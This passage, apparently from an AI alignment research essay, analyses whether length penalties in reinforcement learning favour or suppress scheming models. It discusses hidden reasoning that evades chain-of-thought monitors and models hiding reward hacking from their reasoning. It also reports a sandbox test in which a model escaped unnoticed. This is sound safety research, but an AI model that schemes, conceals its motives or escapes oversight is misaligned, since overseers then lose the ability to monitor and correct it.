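If the schemer in the first row spent another 500 tokens on each ambiguous request, guessing what the grader would prefer, the aligned model would lead by 0.0005. The aligned model trails the schemer in the second row by almost as much. The token counts are invented, but they show that the penalty favours whichever model writes less, which isn't always the aligned one.

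### How developers shorten reasoning

Developers have a commercial reason to penalise length anyway, because tokens cost money. But a fixed penalty on every attempt can reward a model for giving up. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, 7,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.07, so a model with less than a 7 percent chance of solving the problem does better on average by stopping at once.

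Many methods apply a length penalty only to correct answers. In the standard form, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of length $T$ receives a reward of $1-\gamma T$ and a wrong one receives 0. The paper reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *Shorten After You're Right*, by Yuan, Xie and colleagues, also penalises only correct attempts, because penalising length naively can destabilise training and discourage exploration.

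Other methods compare each correct attempt with the other correct attempts at the same task. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author used

$$R = A\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{T-\mu}{s},$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct attempts' lengths, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the learning-speed model. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct attempt of average length earns 0.8, a much shorter one nearly 1, and a much longer one not much more than 0.6. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 2,400 mathematics problems. At most, they cut its output to about 15 percent of the original length. In the runs they checked, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition held up.

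A more selective method, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), uses the median length of the correct attempts as a target. An attempt that exceeds the target incurs a total penalty $P$, which the method divides among the steps of the reasoning. Step $k$ pays a share

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}},$$

where $g_k$ measures how important the step is and $\tau$ controls how sharply the method distinguishes between steps. Suppose an attempt has nine useful steps with $g = 1$ and one step about gaining power with $g = 0$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the step about power pays 45 percent of the penalty, although it is one step in ten. An aligned model's thoughts about an ambiguous request would pay less if they helped it answer. This targets a schemer's overhead much better than a flat price does, but it would miss thoughts about the grader that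 improve the score.

### What training can and can't remove

A relative penalty can lower the reward far more than a flat one for the same 50 extra tokens. If correct attempts vary in length with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, adding 50 tokens to an attempt of average length lowers the reward by about 0.005 in Feron's formula. If training shortens the reasoning and the standard deviation falls to 150, the same addition lowers it by about 0.033.

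However, these losses arise only when the model's attempts differ. If all eight attempts at a task contain the same 50 tokens about power, the mean length rises by 50 tokens, every $z$ stays the same, and the model loses no reward. A flat per-token penalty would reduce every reward in the group by 0.0005, but GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this wouldn't affect the update either.

If some attempts omit the 50 tokens, training could quickly start to favor those attempts. On a task that the model always passes, rewards differ only because of length. By the earlier formula for noise, with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a 50-token difference would stand out after about 1,600 episodes. The size of the penalty per token doesn't change this number, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. If the model sometimes failed the task, the same reward gap of 0.0005 would take about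 4 million episodes to stand out from the variation between passes and fails.

This makes a written passage about power look fairly easy to remove, as long as the model sometimes leaves it out. If the model almost never leaves it out, the passage could survive, as *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* predicted.

### When the schemer stops writing its reasons down

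If a schemer relies on cached habits, a length penalty can remove its visible reasoning about its goal without removing the goal.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* gives two small examples of a length penalty changing a model's strategy in this way. In one, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After 100 training steps with the penalty, its accuracy fell to 84 percent. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no errors. It chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed how it planned the task as well as how much it wrote. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word.

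In the other example, the model had to move one method out of a Python class and return the complete code. The most heavily compressed version often stopped writing before it reached the methods that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed editing, the model returned the complete code. An AI judge that read the model's reasoning couldn't detect the decision to leave code out.

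A schemer could similarly stop writing out its reasoning about power when it does routine tasks. This extrapolates from a 4-billion-parameter model taking shortcuts, and the spelling result comes from about 100 attempts. But it does show that a model under length pressure can adapt its behaviour to the situation without writing down why.

### Reasoning without visible text

The schemer may also keep reasoning about its goal inside the network, where a penalty on tokens doesn't apply. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, passes every token through the same number of layers regardless of what those layers compute, so penalizing computation amounts to penalizing tokens. Carlsmith's ten-step decision to play along could fit within a single forward pass, which would add nothing to the penalty.

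Longer plans are harder to hide. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a transformer can pass results from later layers back to earlier ones only through its written reasoning, so long chains of dependent steps have to go through the text. A schemer could probably decide to earn reward without writing down its reasoning, but designing a backdoor and a cover story for it might take too many steps for that.

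However, models are becoming able to do more without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured this ability by how long the same questions take people. Without written reasoning, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The question length at which frontier models reach that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

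The UK AI Security Institute found a larger jump in its December 2026 report. According to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty from a different test than Ward's, so they don't extend the same trend line.

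Developers seem to have unintentionally produced the ability to reason without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect this ability. It was stronger in models that had lower perplexity before fine-tuning, meaning they predicted text better, and some architectural changes also improved it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. This design would let the model return results to earlier layers without writing them down, which would weaken the limit on hidden plans.

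OpenAI disputes reporting that a new technique made Astra's thoughts less transparent, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was unintentional. A length penalty would give such models a further incentive to reason without writing it out, which they can already do. Developers of looped models could penalize each loop as well as each token, so that the penalty covers at least some of the hidden reasoning.

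### Whether shorter reasoning is still readable

Developers who penalize length may also lose evidence about models' motives. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in readable text, but a length penalty reduces the reward for readable planning more than for silent planning. Research on the overall effect has produced mixed results.

OpenAI's Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe a model whose reasoning became less informative to monitors after compression. They improved its monitorability with an extra training stage that rewarded reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage needed no monitor,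 so it didn't teach the model to fool one. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) suggests that training with a longer context may hold back improvements in monitorability.

In Feron's experiment, penalizing length made reasoning more faithful. The researchers asked a model 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model said in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. It did so more often as the length penalty increased. About 59 percent of the increase at the strongest setting remained after the researchers accounted for the answers being shorter, and they couldn't explain it.

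An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reported that length penalties make reasoning less faithful. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* disagrees, and attributes the difference to how faithfulness is defined. The earlier paper searched for words such as "professor", so it counted a model as faithful even if the model mentioned the hint and then said it would think for itself. The later paper required the reasoning to say that the answer depended on the hint. On that measure, the earlier paper's models also became more faithful. This is encouraging, but admitting to using a professor's hint doesn't expose a model to retraining the way admitting to a plan for power would.

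A schemer would be more likely to hide its motive if it could control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found in November that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. OpenAI had earlier found that control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The difference may come from the models or the training. The UK institute tested control by telling models to omit particular content from their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Length penalties could therefore make concealment easier by keeping reasoning short enough for models to control. The test covered only explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures on how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use.

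If the reasoning stops being informative, developers have to rely more on a model's actions. The institute tested a monitor that had access only to actions, using simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64 percent of the Mythos runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

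### The cost in capability

A price high enough to matter to a schemer also makes useful thought expensive. Assume again that each doubling of reasoning adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. A model that maximises reward keeps thinking until another token would add less than it costs, which happens at

$$T^* = \frac{0.05}{\lambda \ln 2}.$$

The table shows what this implies for a schemer with 50 tokens of overhead.

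| Price per 1,000 tokens | Schemer's loss from overhead | Best length in tokens | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 7,200 | – |
| 0.048 | 0.0024 | 1,500 | −11 points |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 720 | −17 points |

The middle row shows the penalty rate that would cancel the schemer's lead of 0.0024 in the illustrative totals, assuming the aligned model had no overhead. Few developers would accept 11 more failures per 100 tasks to remove a gap that size. A hard limit on length has a similar trade-off. Cutting the limit from 2,000 tokens to 500 would raise the schemer's loss from 0.0018 to 0.0076 and lower both models' success rates by 10 points.

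A length penalty hurts performance much less where extra thinking doesn't help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaked at an intermediate length, so a penalty that trims reasoning beyond the peak could improve a model. But the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept rising with length, so developers who sample many answers and take the most frequent would still lose some accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed.

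*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* suggests that length penalties can harm a model that is still learning to reason, but that suitable limits help models that already reason well. This gives developers a reason to wait until late in training to add a length penalty. By then, one motive may already have an early lead that small differences in reward would take very long to overturn.

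Carlsmith reports Evan Hubinger's broader worry about competitiveness. Larger models have more computation, so a simple algorithm can run for longer inside them. Hubinger therefore expects continued scaling to favour simplicity over speed, which would help schemers if their goals are simpler. Developers could favour speed by choosing the smallest model that fits its training data. But in experiments on "double descent", where error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, a model of about that size performs worst. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that current models don't fit all their training data, so the comparison may not apply to them. Carlsmith adds that some forms of speed pressure come close to using less capable models, though that would also reduce the risk from scheming.

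### Which motives a length penalty favours

Even an effective penalty with few drawbacks wouldn't necessarily produce an aligned model. A reward seeker also skips the reasoning about long-term power, so the penalty favours it as much as an aligned model that needs the same amount of reasoning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that selecting for speed may favour bundles of local habits over both reward seekers and schemers. A model that shortens every function out of habit writes less than one that works out what the developer wants or what the grader likes, but it would make a mistake when a developer needed a longer function.

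An aligned model may also lose useful deliberation. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that length penalties made three models give more curt refusals and fewer explained ones on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. The total number of refusals changed only slightly. Answers to 100 ordinary chat requests showed no meaningful change in tone, confusion, invented facts or amount of information. The harm was therefore limited, but the penalties did reduce explanations that a considerate model might want to give.

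The more sophisticated traps Carlsmith suggests would make the penalty fall more specifically on schemers, because an aligned model doesn't need to work out whether an apparent chance at power is real. Suppose better traps made a schemer spend 200 tokens on this in every episode instead of 50. At a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, its loss would rise from 0.0005 to 0.002, while the aligned model's would stay the same. A patient schemer could still avoid most of this penalty.

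### The missing measurement

No study seems to have measured how a length penalty affects a model's reasoning about grading or long-term goals. Feron's experiment tested hints, shortcuts, refusals and ordinary chat. OpenAI's summary of its November study doesn't mention length penalties, and the UK institute measured what finished models can do but didn't trace those abilities to a particular training pressure.

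The nearest evidence concerns pressure on the content of a model's reasoning rather than its length. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent in relative terms, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A stepwise length penalty might affect a schemer similarly, because it would also put direct pressure on sentences about power.

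An experiment could test whether a length penalty only shortens a model's text or also changes its motive. Researchers would take a model that writes about its grader in a known share of attempts and train copies of it with different penalties on tasks without exploits. They would count how often each copy still mentioned the grader, and plant beliefs about the grader's preferences to test how much its choices still depended on them. They could also add Geodesic's harmless "goblins" habit to measure how quickly the penalty removes words that serve no purpose. If mentions of the grader disappeared as fast as the goblins but the model's choices still followed the grader's preferences, the penalty would have shortened the text without changing the motive. If the choices changed too, the penalty would have affected reward seeking itself. Repeating the test on a model with an installed long-term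 goal would show whether the result extends to scheming.
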